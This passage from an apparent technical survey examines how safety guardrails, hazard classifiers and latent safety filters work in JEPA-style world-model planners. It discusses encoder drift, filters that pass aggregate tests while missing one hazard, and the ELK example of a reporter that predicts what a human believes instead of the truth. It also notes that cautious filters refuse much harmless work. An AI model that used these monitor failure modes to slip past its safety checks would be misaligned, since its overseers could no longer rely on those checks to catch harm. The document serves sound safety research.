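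Zhu and colleagues, two of whom work at AMI Labs, then compared that configuration, JEPA-WM, with DINO-WM, LeWM and a new model of their own on recorded road scenes. Each planner chose among 256 candidate trajectories for the next four seconds. Its goal was the image the car's camera had recorded at the end of those four seconds. The driving score is out of 100, and the benchmark multiplies it by several safety terms.

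| Model | Planning time per scene (s) | Distance from the real final position (m) | Score without safety terms | Score with safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.7 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 48.3 |
| DINO-WM | 91.8 | 3.9 | 91.4 | 68.3 |
| JEPA-WM | 101.0 | 4.0 | 90.9 | 74.2 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 0.8 | 4.2 | 92.4 | 76.6 |

These figures come from 100 scenes, so small differences mean little. LeWM, which did very well at pushing a block, missed the final position by 12 metres. The two models with dense representations were far more accurate, but they took over a minute and a half to plan four seconds of driving. Zhu and colleagues' model compresses the dense representation and plans with similar accuracy in under a second.

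In the last two columns, which matter more for the safety claim, every planner lost at least 15 points when the score included the safety terms. Zhu and colleagues explain that this kind of planning "does not explicitly optimize for safety". On all 12,146 test scenes, their best version scored 86.5 without the safety terms and 72.9 with them. A reactive policy that used the same compressed representation to imitate human drivers, with no picture of the future to aim for, scored 85.4 with the safety terms included. This suggests that predicting consequences adds little safety by itself. If the cost contains only the distance to a goal, nothing penalizes a predicted collision on the way there. The result is not evidence against guardrail costs, since the planner had none.

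### When distance is a poor guide

Even for reaching a goal, latent distance has problems. In a maze, a state just behind a wall may look close to the goal although the route to it is long. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, trained the encoder so that the distance between two vectors estimates how many steps separate the two states. They define the value of a state s for a goal g as

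V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖

where E is the encoder. For every recorded step that has not yet reached the goal, training moves V(s[t], g) towards −1 + γV(s[t+1], g), with γ slightly below 1. Each additional step thus adds about one unit of distance. The loss also weights errors unequally, so that the estimate follows the shorter routes in the data more than the average ones.

The tests used two simulated tasks, each with 1,000 random trajectories as training data. The planner started from 2,000 random variations of an action sequence and gave more weight to those with lower cost. In the first task, the agent had to get through a door in a wall. When it took small steps, success rose from 55% with variance and covariance penalties to 71% with the best learned distance. With larger steps, it rose from 89% to 96%. In the second task, which used mazes with layouts the model had never seen, success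 rose from 54% to 63%, while a model trained with the slowly moving copy succeeded only 4% of the time.

The best version used a distance that can differ by direction, which makes sense when going back is harder than getting there. Its encoder learned only from the value loss, and the predictor was trained afterwards. Training the encoder on prediction as well made the results worse, which fits poorly with the idea that learning to predict yields the best representation for planning. However, the tasks were very simple, and Destrade and colleagues expect prediction to help more in environments with some randomness.

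Hierarchy is another way to get a better cost function. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged ant that had to cross a maze. Distances at the lowest level were almost constant until the ant was near the goal, so they gave the planner little guidance. At higher levels they rose smoothly along the corridors. Success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, using less computation, but fell to 63% with four. On Push-T, a third level made planning worse, probably because the episodes were too short to provide enough training data. For DROID, Zhang and colleagues only compared planned arm movements with recorded ones, and they name control of a physical robot as a next step.

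Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, shortened the plans instead. Their model predicts the result of a whole skill, such as stacking one block on another, in a single step. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on simulated block tasks that needed up to six skills, and less often on longer tasks. This version relied on hand-written rules about which actions are possible, for example that the robot can't move a block with another on top. Those rules accounted for much of its advantage over versions that learned their own actions. On tasks of more than six skills, the weak point was the search rather than the world model.

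### Which parts of the design exist

The parts that predict and search exist and work on short tasks. Most of the parts the safety claim depends on are missing from DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2, LeWM, AD-E2E-JEPA and the planners of Zhang, Destrade and their colleagues.

| Part of the 2022 design | State in these systems |
|---|---|
| Perception and world model | Present |
| Search over actions | Present, by sampling or by gradient |
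| Planning at several levels | Present in simulation, with up to four levels |
| Several predicted futures for one plan | Absent; each predictor gives a single future |
| Memory of past states and their costs | Absent; some predictors see a few recent frames |
| Critic | Partial; a learned distance to the goal, but no forecast of intrinsic cost |
| Intrinsic cost | Absent |
| Guardrail costs | Absent |
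| Configurator | Absent; researchers choose the goal and the settings |

A world model that predicts only one future can't represent a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision, so the planner can't average costs over possible outcomes or examine the worst case.

These papers understandably lack guardrails, since they are about prediction and search. Even in LeCun's Brown slides, the diagram of planning with DINO-WM includes only a distance to the target state. Some systems do contain simpler limits. The *V-JEPA 2* planner considers only small movements, which bring the hand at most about 13 centimetres closer to its goal per step. This limit is reliable because it applies to the commands themselves and needs no learned representation, but it can't keep the hand away from a person. The block-stacking rules exclude impossible actions, and an engineer could write rules against dangerous ones in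 the same form. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* comes closest to a guardrail on predicted states, because its extra output can support planning that takes explicit physical constraints into account where they are available.

That extra output supplies information that a guardrail needs and most world models lack, such as the distance between a robot and a person. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 163 papers that had built world models and found only 6 with a way to query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Only 5 of the 163 were JEPA models, partly because the survey concentrates on models that generate images or scenes.

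A first test of guardrail costs could use little compute, since LeWM has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. Researchers could add a cost whenever the model predicts that the block in Push-T will cross a forbidden strip of the table, then count how often the block actually crosses it.

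## Tying a fixed cost function to a learned representation

Even if the designers know exactly what they want to penalize, the cost function they write and freeze has to be computed from a vector of numbers whose meaning nobody chose. In LeCun's 2022 design, the input to the intrinsic cost is either the perception module's estimate of the present state or the world model's prediction of a future state, rather than the camera image. The hardwired function therefore depends on two trained networks, and a gap or a change in either can alter what it penalizes.

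### Gauges and concepts

Some of the drives on LeCun's list need little more than a sensor. A battery sensor measures charge, and a thermometer registers extreme heat. The units of these readings stay the same however the encoder changes. Engineers can copy the readings unaltered into fixed positions of the state vector, where the cost function reads them, and train the world model to predict them along with the rest of the state. They can also check each prediction against the actual reading a moment later.

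No gauge measures joy in nearby humans, which is also on the list, or harm to a person. For costs like these, the designers need a reader, a function trained on labelled examples to recover the concept from the latent state. They can freeze the reader after training, but it is still a learned component inside the part of the agent that LeCun describes as hardwired.

Extra sensors can move some hazards from the second group to the first. A thermal camera, for instance, gives a numerical reading of overheating. But most of a robot's sensors measure the robot itself. A force sensor in the wrist detects a blow to the robot's hand, but not a pan sliding off the counter onto someone's foot.

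### A classifier for spilled sweets

Work on robot safety filters has produced readers of this kind. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A formula for spilled sweets in terms of positions and forces would be extremely hard to write, whereas a person can label a picture of a spill at a glance. They labelled the images in 1,300 recordings by hand, encoded them, and trained a small network ℓ to give a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. The loss for each example is

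max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) if the state is safe, and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) if it is a failure

so it reaches zero only when the network is right by a margin of at least δ.

The robot used this classifier in a filter that checks each action a policy proposes and overrides the dangerous ones. A second network estimates whether a failure has already become unavoidable. One deliberately poor policy often spilled about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it spilled less than 5% in all but one run. A planner could also use the classifier as a guardrail cost by applying ℓ to every predicted state, which LeCun's design does not rule out.

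Nakamura and colleagues note that even if such a filter were solved perfectly, it would offer an assurance only within the robot's own representation of the world. In their example, a simulated car's world model was trained without right turns, so the filter classified positions as unsafe if only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. That error was cautious, but a model trained without examples of some kind of crash would presumably lead the filter to classify dangerous positions as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that the filter also depends on imagined futures, both in training and in use. A classifier that is right about real observations can therefore still be wrong about predicted ones.

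### Features that the encoder drops

Nothing that reads a representation can recover information the encoder has discarded. Earlier experiments showed that LeWM keeps a cube's position but loses most of its rotation. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the lost feature can be the one a controller needs most. The paper studies unstable modes, which are ways of moving in which a small deviation grows by itself, as when a balanced pole starts to tip.

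The proof is short enough to follow with two numbers. Let u be a tilt that grows by 20% at every step unless an action corrects it, and v a vibration that halves at every step:

u[t+1] = 1.2 u[t] + a[t]

v[t+1] = 0.5 v[t] + a[t]

Suppose the encoder can output only one number and keeps only v, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The predictor can compute the next v perfectly from the present v and the action, so the prediction loss is zero. If v follows a bell curve in the data, the SIGReg penalty is also at its minimum, even though the latent representation contains nothing about the tilt. With no correction, a tilt of 0.01 grows to 0.38 in twenty steps. This example shows that standard JEPA training can produce such an encoder, but not how often it does. In a test on a simplified cart with a balanced pole, a model trained this way learned a badly wrong estimate of the unstable direction,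 and the controller built on it failed to keep the pole up.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) analyzes the safety of a similar system. The encoder keeps one quantity and drops another that grows over time and makes the true state increasingly dangerous. The system stays safe forever if the dropped quantity starts at zero, but becomes arbitrarily unsafe if it starts slightly above zero. Both runs produce identical latent states and actions, so any function of those states and actions gives the same output for both. Monitoring prediction errors doesn't help either, because the latent model is exact.

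The impossibility result depends on all of those conditions. If the hidden quantity decays on its own, or can reduce safety only by a limited amount, designers can protect the agent with a margin at least as large as the largest difference in true safety between states that share a latent vector. They would still need to know that difference, which they cannot determine from the latent vector.

To remedy this, Toso and colleagues propose a longer version of the loss that Zhang and colleagues needed for DROID. A network reconstructs the whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. They prove that, for linear systems, exact reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction that the actions can influence within the sequence. Like the shorter version, this loss does nothing specifically to make the encoder keep information about bystanders.

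Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested a world model trained with this remedy. A planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze containing one randomly placed block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same proposed action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The model's latent vectors for the two scenes in a pair were almost identical, typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those for dangerous scenes from different pairs. The encoder had dropped the block from its representation, although the block was plainly visible in every camera image.

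They then compared three ways of using safety labels. The first trains a classifier on the finished world model. The second adds the labels to the world model's own training, and the third gives the labels a separate small encoder that reads the same images. They set each threshold so that the classifier would accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| What the classifier reads | Scene pairs told apart | Dangerous actions accepted, where the block was the danger | Safe actions refused |
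|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent state | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| The same, with labels in its training | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The first classifier met its 2% target overall while accepting more than 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. This was possible because walls caused most of the danger, and the ball's position is enough to predict a collision with a wall. An agent could likewise pass an aggregate safety test while failing to detect one kind of hazard. With the filters based on the first two representations, the planner also reached only 39% and 32% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% with the separate encoder and 72% with no filter.

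Adding labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little. Mootz and colleagues gave the label loss a weight of one and trained that model once, in one environment, so a heavier weight might do better. Still, the result suggests that an encoder may not keep a feature just because one term of its loss rewards it.

### Hazards that the sensors barely show

Sometimes the observations themselves lack the necessary information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a test of a safety filter on a real robot arm, which held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both an ordinary and a thermal camera, but failed to lift it 85% of the time with the ordinary camera alone, because colour images reveal little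 about temperature.

In the second case, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The planner has to predict a spill beforehand, but a classifier of present states would look excellent without doing so, because the camera clearly shows a spill once it happens. For more than half of the movements that spilled rice, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor on the gripper made that mistake once in 50 trials.

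The team partly fixed both problems. For the wax, they trained a model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct the thermal images as well. This model lifted the pan every time, but it still could not tell when the wax was near the limit, and it stepped in earlier and at more variable temperatures than the model with the thermal camera. It had apparently learned that lifting a pan prevents overheating. For the rice, the team recorded 50 spills and lowered the threshold until the filter would let through only about 12% of them. Both models then spilled from the full bottle in 14% of trials. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only robot went ahead 18% of the time and the robot with touch 60%. So a designer can make an agent with poor information cautious, but the agent will then refuse a lot of harmless work.

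### Distances and irreversible steps

A representation can also keep a feature but arrange it badly for the planner. Planners like LeWM's choose actions by latent distance to a goal, and a cup that has slid across a table may land about as far away as a cup that has tipped over. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, proposes to train the encoder so that distance reflects whether a change can be undone. The distance from x to y counts only the coordinates in which y is larger:

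d(x → y) = Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

Suppose a learned representation places an upright cup at (3, 1) and a tipped cup at (1, 2), and the cost function adds up only the increases in each coordinate. The cost is 0 + 1 = 1 from upright to tipped and 2 + 0 = 2 from tipped to upright. Straight-line distance would be the same in both directions.

Hu trains the encoder by taking an observation and a later one from the same recording, then mixing the later one with observations from other pairs. The encoder has to make the true successor the most probable candidate, where each candidate's probability is proportional to e^(−d). This loss also prevents collapse, since an encoder that maps everything to one point can do no better than chance. If cups tip over in the data and never stand up again, training lowers the distance from upright to tipped and raises the return distance. The return distance then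 serves as a danger score for the step, without anyone having to label tipping as bad.

Hu tested the method in four simulated worlds, drawn as 32-by-32-pixel images, with 50,000 random steps of data from each. Each world has irreversible steps: a hard push can tip a cup, an agent can walk off a cliff, a box in the puzzle game Sokoban can get stuck against a wall, and a leaning pole can fall. Hu scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen irreversible step a higher danger score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. All four methods used the same small encoder but trained it differently.

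| Training method | Cup | Cliff | Sokoban | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly changing copy of the encoder | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Variance and covariance penalties | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| LeWM (prediction and SIGReg) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Sense | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The comparison somewhat favors Sense. The other methods have symmetric distances, which give no separate return distance, so Hu scored them by the length of the step. No one had trained them to mark danger, and Hu did not train a classifier on their representations to see whether the information was there. The 0.05 in the last column suggests that it sometimes was. Irreversible steps were almost always the shorter ones in that representation, so reversing the sign of the score would have detected them very well. LeWM's planner uses distance in its representation, and the table does establish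 that this distance is no guide to irreversibility.

The planning results support this, at least over longer distances. When the goal was three steps away, LeWM succeeded in 96% to 100% of trials and Sense in 99% to 100%. When it was up to forty steps away, the three other methods failed in 38% to 52% of trials with the cup and 41% to 76% at the cliff, mostly through irreversible events, while Sense failed in 0% with the cup and 1% at the cliff. When Hu replaced the learned predictions with exact ones, LeWM still failed 54% of the time with the cup and 42% at the cliff, because the planner was following a misleading distance. In a version where the planner searched only one step ahead and the direct route led over the cliff, LeWM's agent reached none of its goals and fell in 64% of runs, while the Sense agent reached 87% of its goals and never fell.

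This is one preprint by a single author on toy tasks, and Hu describes the experiments as small in scale. The pendulum still fell in 22% of the hardest trials. Irreversibility is also only loosely related to harm. Boiling an egg is irreversible but harmless, and a robot can harm someone by locking them in a room for an hour, even though the door can be unlocked. The planner also has no rule against irreversible steps. It minimizes the round-trip distance to the goal, so it keeps the cup upright when the goal picture shows an upright cup, and it would try to tip the cup if the picture showed a tipped one.

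### When the encoder keeps learning

Suppose the encoder keeps everything that matters and the designers have fitted a function that reads its representation well. LeCun's agent is meant to keep learning about the world, and only the intrinsic cost is immutable, so the representation can change while the function that reads it stays the same.

In a small example with invented numbers, a kitchen robot's encoder turns each image into two numbers. At first z₁ is the heat of a pan and z₂ is the brightness of the room, both in standard deviations from the average. The designers freeze the linear cost c = 1·z₁ + 0·z₂ and forbid any state that costs more than 1.5. The encoder then trains on more video and ends up with the same information turned through 60 degrees:

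z₁′ = 0.5 z₁ − 0.87 z₂

z₂′ = 0.87 z₁ + 0.5 z₂

The frozen cost still reads the first number, which is now a mixture of heat and darkness.

| Scene | Heat | Brightness | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pan, bright kitchen | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 (forbidden) | −0.3 (allowed) |
| Hot pan, average light | 2 | 0 | 2.0 (forbidden) | 1.0 (allowed) |
| Cool pan, dark kitchen | −1 | −2.5 | −1.0 (allowed) | 1.7 (forbidden) |

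Nothing in LeWM's training loss discourages this change. Once the predictor has adapted, rotating all the vectors preserves every distance between a prediction and its target, and a round Gaussian cloud keeps its shape under rotation. (Toso and colleagues use this fact in their proof, where any rotation of the encoder does equally well.) The robot would also reach its goals as reliably as before, because the new encoder processes the goal image too, so tests of task performance wouldn't reveal the fault. The critic wouldn't correct it either, because it learns to predict whatever the intrinsic cost outputs.

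A clean rotation of the representation is a simplified case. An encoder that continues training from its old weights probably drifts gradually and unevenly, so the frozen cost function would get a little worse with each update.

Critics of the 2022 paper asked how an immutable cost could work on a changing representation. One reply is that immutability is a matter of degree. Engineers will replace even a hardwired cost between versions of the agent, so in effect it changes very slowly. They could slow the encoder and the world model to the same pace, particularly the upper levels where the abstract concepts are, and refit the costs with each new version. This would work, and it resembles how companies already release software. But it gives up a good part of the design's appeal, which is that the agent revises its understanding of the world as it goes. Users would also have to accept an agent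 whose main concepts might stay the same for years.

### When a concept has no counterpart

In the kitchen example, retraining moved the heat of the pan to a different direction, and new weights of 0.5 and 0.87 on z₁′ and z₂′ would recover it exactly. A larger change in how the agent models the world may leave no direction that corresponds to heat. Peter de Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal refers to states or objects in its model of the world, so the goal may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces the model. For small models with finitely many states, he suggested matching old states to new ones by how they behave under the agent's actions, then carrying the values across. This assigns values to the new states, but matching behaviour need not preserve whatever made the old states valuable.

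John Wentworth described a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things such as friends, homes or dignity as their own models of the world represent them. To tie a cost to one of these, a designer has to find the corresponding variable in the machine's model, and there may not be one. A simple model might represent harm to a person by distinguishing injured bodies from uninjured ones. A better model might instead represent tissue damage, stress and changes in the odds of later illness, none of which is harm by itself. Many combinations of these would fit every labelled example but differ on whether a risky operation that the patient has consented to counts as harm.

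It is unclear how often this will happen. Wentworth has also argued that very different learning systems tend to learn much the same concepts. If so, most of what people care about would have a counterpart in the learned representation. LeWM offers a little support, since it learned to represent a cube's position without being explicitly trained to, but position is a far simpler concept than harm or consent.

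The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described a further problem in its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal state may well register the theft, so the researchers would like to train a "reporter" that answers questions from that state. But they can train it only on cases where people know the answer. In those cases, an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Training therefore gives no reason to expect the honest one, and the two differ when the camera misleads people, which is when they need the reporter.

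A latent hazard classifier uses a learned representation to predict whether one particular hazard is present. Kim and colleagues labelled a spill whenever more than five grains of rice were visible in the camera image, so their classifier may have learned to recognize either spilled rice or images that look like a spill. The difference hardly matters for rice on a table, but it would matter for an agent that searches through many plans, because some of them may spill the rice where the camera can't see it.

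### What designers can do about it

Designers can stop drift altogether by freezing the encoder, as in DINO-WM. The Skittles classifier used the same frozen encoder. The predictor can keep learning because its targets stay in the same coordinates. But if the robot meets a kind of object that the encoder represents poorly, further training can't improve that representation.

If the encoder has to keep learning, designers can retrain the reader after each update. To do this, they store the labelled images rather than the latent vectors and pass them through the new encoder. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a method that needs less work. The operator supplies a picture of what to avoid, and the filter treats latent states sufficiently similar to it as failures. Like a goal picture, the picture can still be used after the encoder changes, although the similarity threshold would need to be set again.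 However, the method relies on latent distance, and Hu's tipped cups are a reason to be wary of that.

If the cost function is refitted with every encoder update, only the labelled examples are immutable. Someone has to control the refitting, or the system loses the protection against drift that LeCun wanted from a hardwired cost. The examples also need to be varied enough to define the concept in situations that the new encoder can distinguish but the old one couldn't.

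A more direct approach is to reserve part of the latent vector for the quantities the costs need and train those coordinates on known values, such as the distance to the nearest person. This keeps the meaning of the coordinates stable while the rest of the representation changes, but it works much better for distances and temperatures than for harm. The maze experiment also suggests that supervision may need its own encoder to have much effect.

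A separate encoder fits awkwardly into LeCun's design, though. In the maze, it processed the current camera images, and its classifier evaluated a single proposed action, five short pushes followed by braking. A guardrail cost has to score every state along a plan, but future states have no camera images to encode. Designers would have to train a second world model to predict the safety encoder's vectors, and those predictions could be wrong, just as the first model's could.

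## Penalties, hard constraints and proofs of safety

A guardrail that measures exactly the right feature can still fail to restrain the agent, because its effect depends heavily on the mathematical form it takes in the planner. LeCun's 2023 MIT slides describe guardrails both as cost terms and as constraints.

### The price of a violation

With a weighted penalty, the agent looks for the plan with the lowest value of

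T + w · n

where T is the task cost, n the predicted number of violations and w the weight. Suppose plan A has a task cost of 10 and no violation, while plan B has a task cost of 2 and one violation. With a weight of 5, A costs 10 and B costs 7, so the agent chooses B. To prevent this, the weight has to exceed 8, the amount that B saves on the task. A weight of 9 is enough here, but it fails on the next task where a violation saves 10.

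If the violation in plan B has only a 1% chance of happening and the planner averages over outcomes, B costs 2 + 0.01w, so the weight must exceed 800 for the planner to prefer plan A. Designers could set it to a million as a precaution, but then a one-in-100,000 chance of a violation would cost 10, as much as plan A, and the agent would expend great effort to avoid negligible risks. Penalties make sense for minor harms such as scuffed walls. To rely on them for serious harms, designers would have to know in advance the most that any violation could reduce a plan's cost.

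A hard constraint removes the price. The agent minimizes T only over plans that satisfy

g(s[t]) ≤ 0 at every step t

where g is positive in unsafe states. Plan B is then inadmissible however much it saves. If predictions are uncertain, designers also have to decide which outcomes count. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation to some small δ. A worst-case constraint requires safety in every outcome in a chosen set U.

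| Form | Rule | Plan B, with a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | Minimize T + w · (average n) | Chosen unless w exceeds 800 |
| Hard constraint on one forecast | Minimize T with g(s[t]) ≤ 0 at every step | Chosen if the forecast shows the likely outcome |
| Chance constraint | Minimize T with P(n > 0) ≤ δ | Excluded if δ is below 1% |
| Worst-case constraint | Minimize T with g(s[t]) ≤ 0 for every outcome in U | Excluded if U contains the bad outcome |

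So a hard constraint can be weaker than it sounds, since LeWM and similar world models predict only one future.

Designers have to specify the period a chance constraint covers. If δ is 1% per decision and the risks are independent, an agent that uses its full allowance has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 decisions. Worst-case constraints don't accumulate risk like this, but they protect only against outcomes in U. If U contains everything a pedestrian could physically do, a delivery robot can't pass anyone on a pavement, because the person might jump in front of it. If the designers leave the jump out of U, the constraint doesn't protect a person who jumps.

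### When every plan breaks a rule

Suppose a child runs into the road so close to a car that the car must either hit the child or drive onto the pavement. If hard constraints forbid both, the car has no admissible plan, and the constraints alone give it no reason to choose an empty pavement over hitting the child.

Designers can let the planner break a constraint at a cost. It then minimizes

T + w · (ν[1] + … + ν[H]), with g(s[t]) ≤ ν[t] and ν[t] ≥ 0

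where the slack ν[t] measures how badly the plan breaks the constraint at step t. This problem always has a solution, but the weight is back. If w is large enough, the planner uses slack only when it has no alternative, and how large that is depends again on how much a violation can save. Ranking the plans first by total violation and only then by task cost avoids the weight. Designers still have to put different violations on one scale, since hitting a child and mounting a kerb are not equally bad.

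The agent can instead run a fallback, such as braking or handing control to a person. Braking suits a slow robot but not an aircraft in flight, so the fallback has to be safe in the state where the agent uses it.

Planners that sample action sequences may also fail to find an admissible plan when one exists. If each random step has an 80% chance of being safe, about 11% of ten-step sequences are safe throughout, but only 0.12% of thirty-step sequences are. A sample of 300 thirty-step sequences would contain fewer than one safe sequence on average. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) points out that when a sampler finds no safe sequence, it is unclear whether none exists or too few were sampled.

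### Staying out of dead ends

It is better to avoid states from which every plan fails. Suppose a robot is rolling towards a staircase at 3 metres per step and can reduce its speed by 1 metre per step at each step. If it brakes at once, it moves 2 metres, then 1, then stops, so it needs 3 metres. At 2 metres from the edge, it has not yet violated any constraint, but it will fall whatever it does.

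Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for finding such states. Let h(s) be the robot's distance from the edge, negative once it has gone over. The value V(s) is the smallest h that the robot will ever reach if it takes the best possible evasive action from now on. At 2 metres and full speed, V is −1, while at 4 metres it is +1. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation that defines V:

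V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the standard name for the set of doomed states, the backward reachable tube. If a guardrail requires V ≥ 0 where it would otherwise require h ≥ 0, every admissible state has at least one admissible action, so the agent never runs out of plans. This holds only if f is correct.

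Exact calculation is practical only for systems with few variables. For robots with cameras, researchers train a network to approximate V on a world model's predictions. The network in the Skittles experiment that estimated whether a spill had become unavoidable was of this kind. According to Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, this training uses a modified equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

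Here ℓ is the hazard classifier, z′ is the predicted next state and γ is slightly below 1. The modification makes training stable but gives less weight to distant dangers. Suppose ℓ is +1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, a state 69 steps before the failure already has a slightly positive value, even though the agent cannot avoid failing. Setting the safety threshold above zero reduces this problem.

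A control barrier function imposes a simpler rule, which limits how fast the agent may approach danger:

h(s[t+1]) ≥ (1 − α) h(s[t])

With α = 0.05, a robot 2 metres from a hazard has to be at least 1.9 metres away after the next step, then at least 1.805, and so on. Each bound is 95% of the last, so h never becomes negative. This works only if every safe state has an action that satisfies the rule. Distance alone doesn't meet that condition for the robot near the stairs, so a proper barrier function would also have to account for speed.

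The proof fails if the model is slightly wrong. Suppose the world model overestimates the next distance by 0.1 metres at every step. The guarantee is then only h(s[t+1]) ≥ 0.95 h(s[t]) − 0.1, and a robot that starts 2 metres away can enter the hazard on the fourteenth step. Designers can repair the proof by adding 0.1 metres to the required distance. In general, if predictions in the latent space are wrong by at most ε, and h changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, the extra margin is L · ε. Mootz and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of this kind by Lutkus and colleagues. That proof requires knowing the largest error over a whole region of states, which no finite number of tests can reveal for a learned model.

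### Filters that check each action

A safety filter, like the one in the Skittles experiment, replaces dangerous actions with a backup action. The idea goes back at least to the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a simple verified controller takes over from a more capable unverified one when the system nears the edge of the safe region. A filter can override either a planner or a reactive policy.

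The safety filter's guarantee works by induction. Let C be the set of states from which the backup, such as braking, avoids failure for good. The filter accepts an action only if the next state will be in C. If it rejects the action, the agent is still in C, so the backup is safe. A perfect filter of this kind solves the problem of having no admissible plan, because the agent can always use the backup.

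Learned filters make mistakes, so Mootz and colleagues limit how often theirs accepts a dangerous action. They took one dangerous action from each of 598 recorded episodes and set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest danger score the classifier gave them. If a new dangerous action comes from the same distribution, its chance of scoring below the threshold, and so being accepted, is at most 2%. This procedure, called conformal calibration, guarantees the bound however poor the classifier is, but a worse classifier will reject more safe actions.

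In Mootz and colleagues' maze, this caution made the filters refuse many more safe actions. When they lowered the permitted rate of missed dangers from 20% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 4% to 67% with the world model's latent state, and from 4% to 28% with the separate safety encoder. They also calculated that, to miss none of the recorded dangers, a filter that made a single decision for each group of similar states and actions would have to refuse at least 96% of safe actions with the latent state and at least 44% with the separate encoder.

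The filters were calibrated on random actions rather than actions chosen by a planner, and a bound for planned actions is left to future work. The 2% also applies to each dangerous proposal separately, and an episode can contain several. With the best filter, about 7% of the planner's episodes still ended in contact with a wall or the block, compared with 48% without a filter.

A safety filter that relies on a world model can fail when the model is wrong. Cao and Bansal added a slippery zone to a car simulation after training, and there the car moved 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. An earlier filter, which checks whether several predictors disagree, didn't react because all of them were wrong in the same way. The method from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, which checks whether value estimates are consistent with each other, also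 failed to react in time. The car crashed in both cases.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next observation. They use recent errors to set a radius q and then take the worst value within that distance of the predicted state ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, q increased and the filter intervened before the crash. The method also worked with delayed camera images on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, where it rescued twice as many of the failing throws as the best alternative.

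Cao and Bansal's theorem is much weaker than these results might suggest. With the settings for a simulated arm, it guarantees with 95% probability that the true latent state lies outside the radius on at most 30% of steps, plus a term that shrinks over longer episodes. It also assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes. They state that the method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

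### Hard constraints in a learned world model

Huang and colleagues' SafeDreamer agent, introduced in 2024, already used constrained planning with a world model. Younger describes it as combining a constrained version of the cross-entropy method with Lagrangian penalties. The weight on such a penalty usually rises during training while violations exceed a limit and falls when they drop below it. Designers then don't have to guess the weight, but the method limits only the average number of violations. Suppose the limit is 0.1 violations per episode and the only choices are plans A and B. The weight settles near 8, where the plans score equally, and the agent can meet the limit by choosing B in one episode out of ten.

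Younger applies a barrier condition to every step of every plan. The world model is a small JEPA with 32 numbers per latent vector. Younger trained it on recorded data from two simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a series of goals without entering a hazard. Another network learned to estimate the distance to the nearest hazard, and the barrier h is this estimate minus a safety margin. The robot's sensors measure distance directly, so it is not hard to estimate.

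To solve the constrained problem, Younger uses successive convexification. The planner starts from a candidate plan and replaces the networks with linear approximations that are accurate near that plan. It solves this simpler problem, then repeats the process from the new plan. The approximations are good only if the networks don't bend too sharply. A network is Lipschitz with bound L if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most L · d. Younger bounds every layer in this way and smooths the functions between layers, then proves that the error of the approximation is at most

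(β / 2) · ‖Δ‖²

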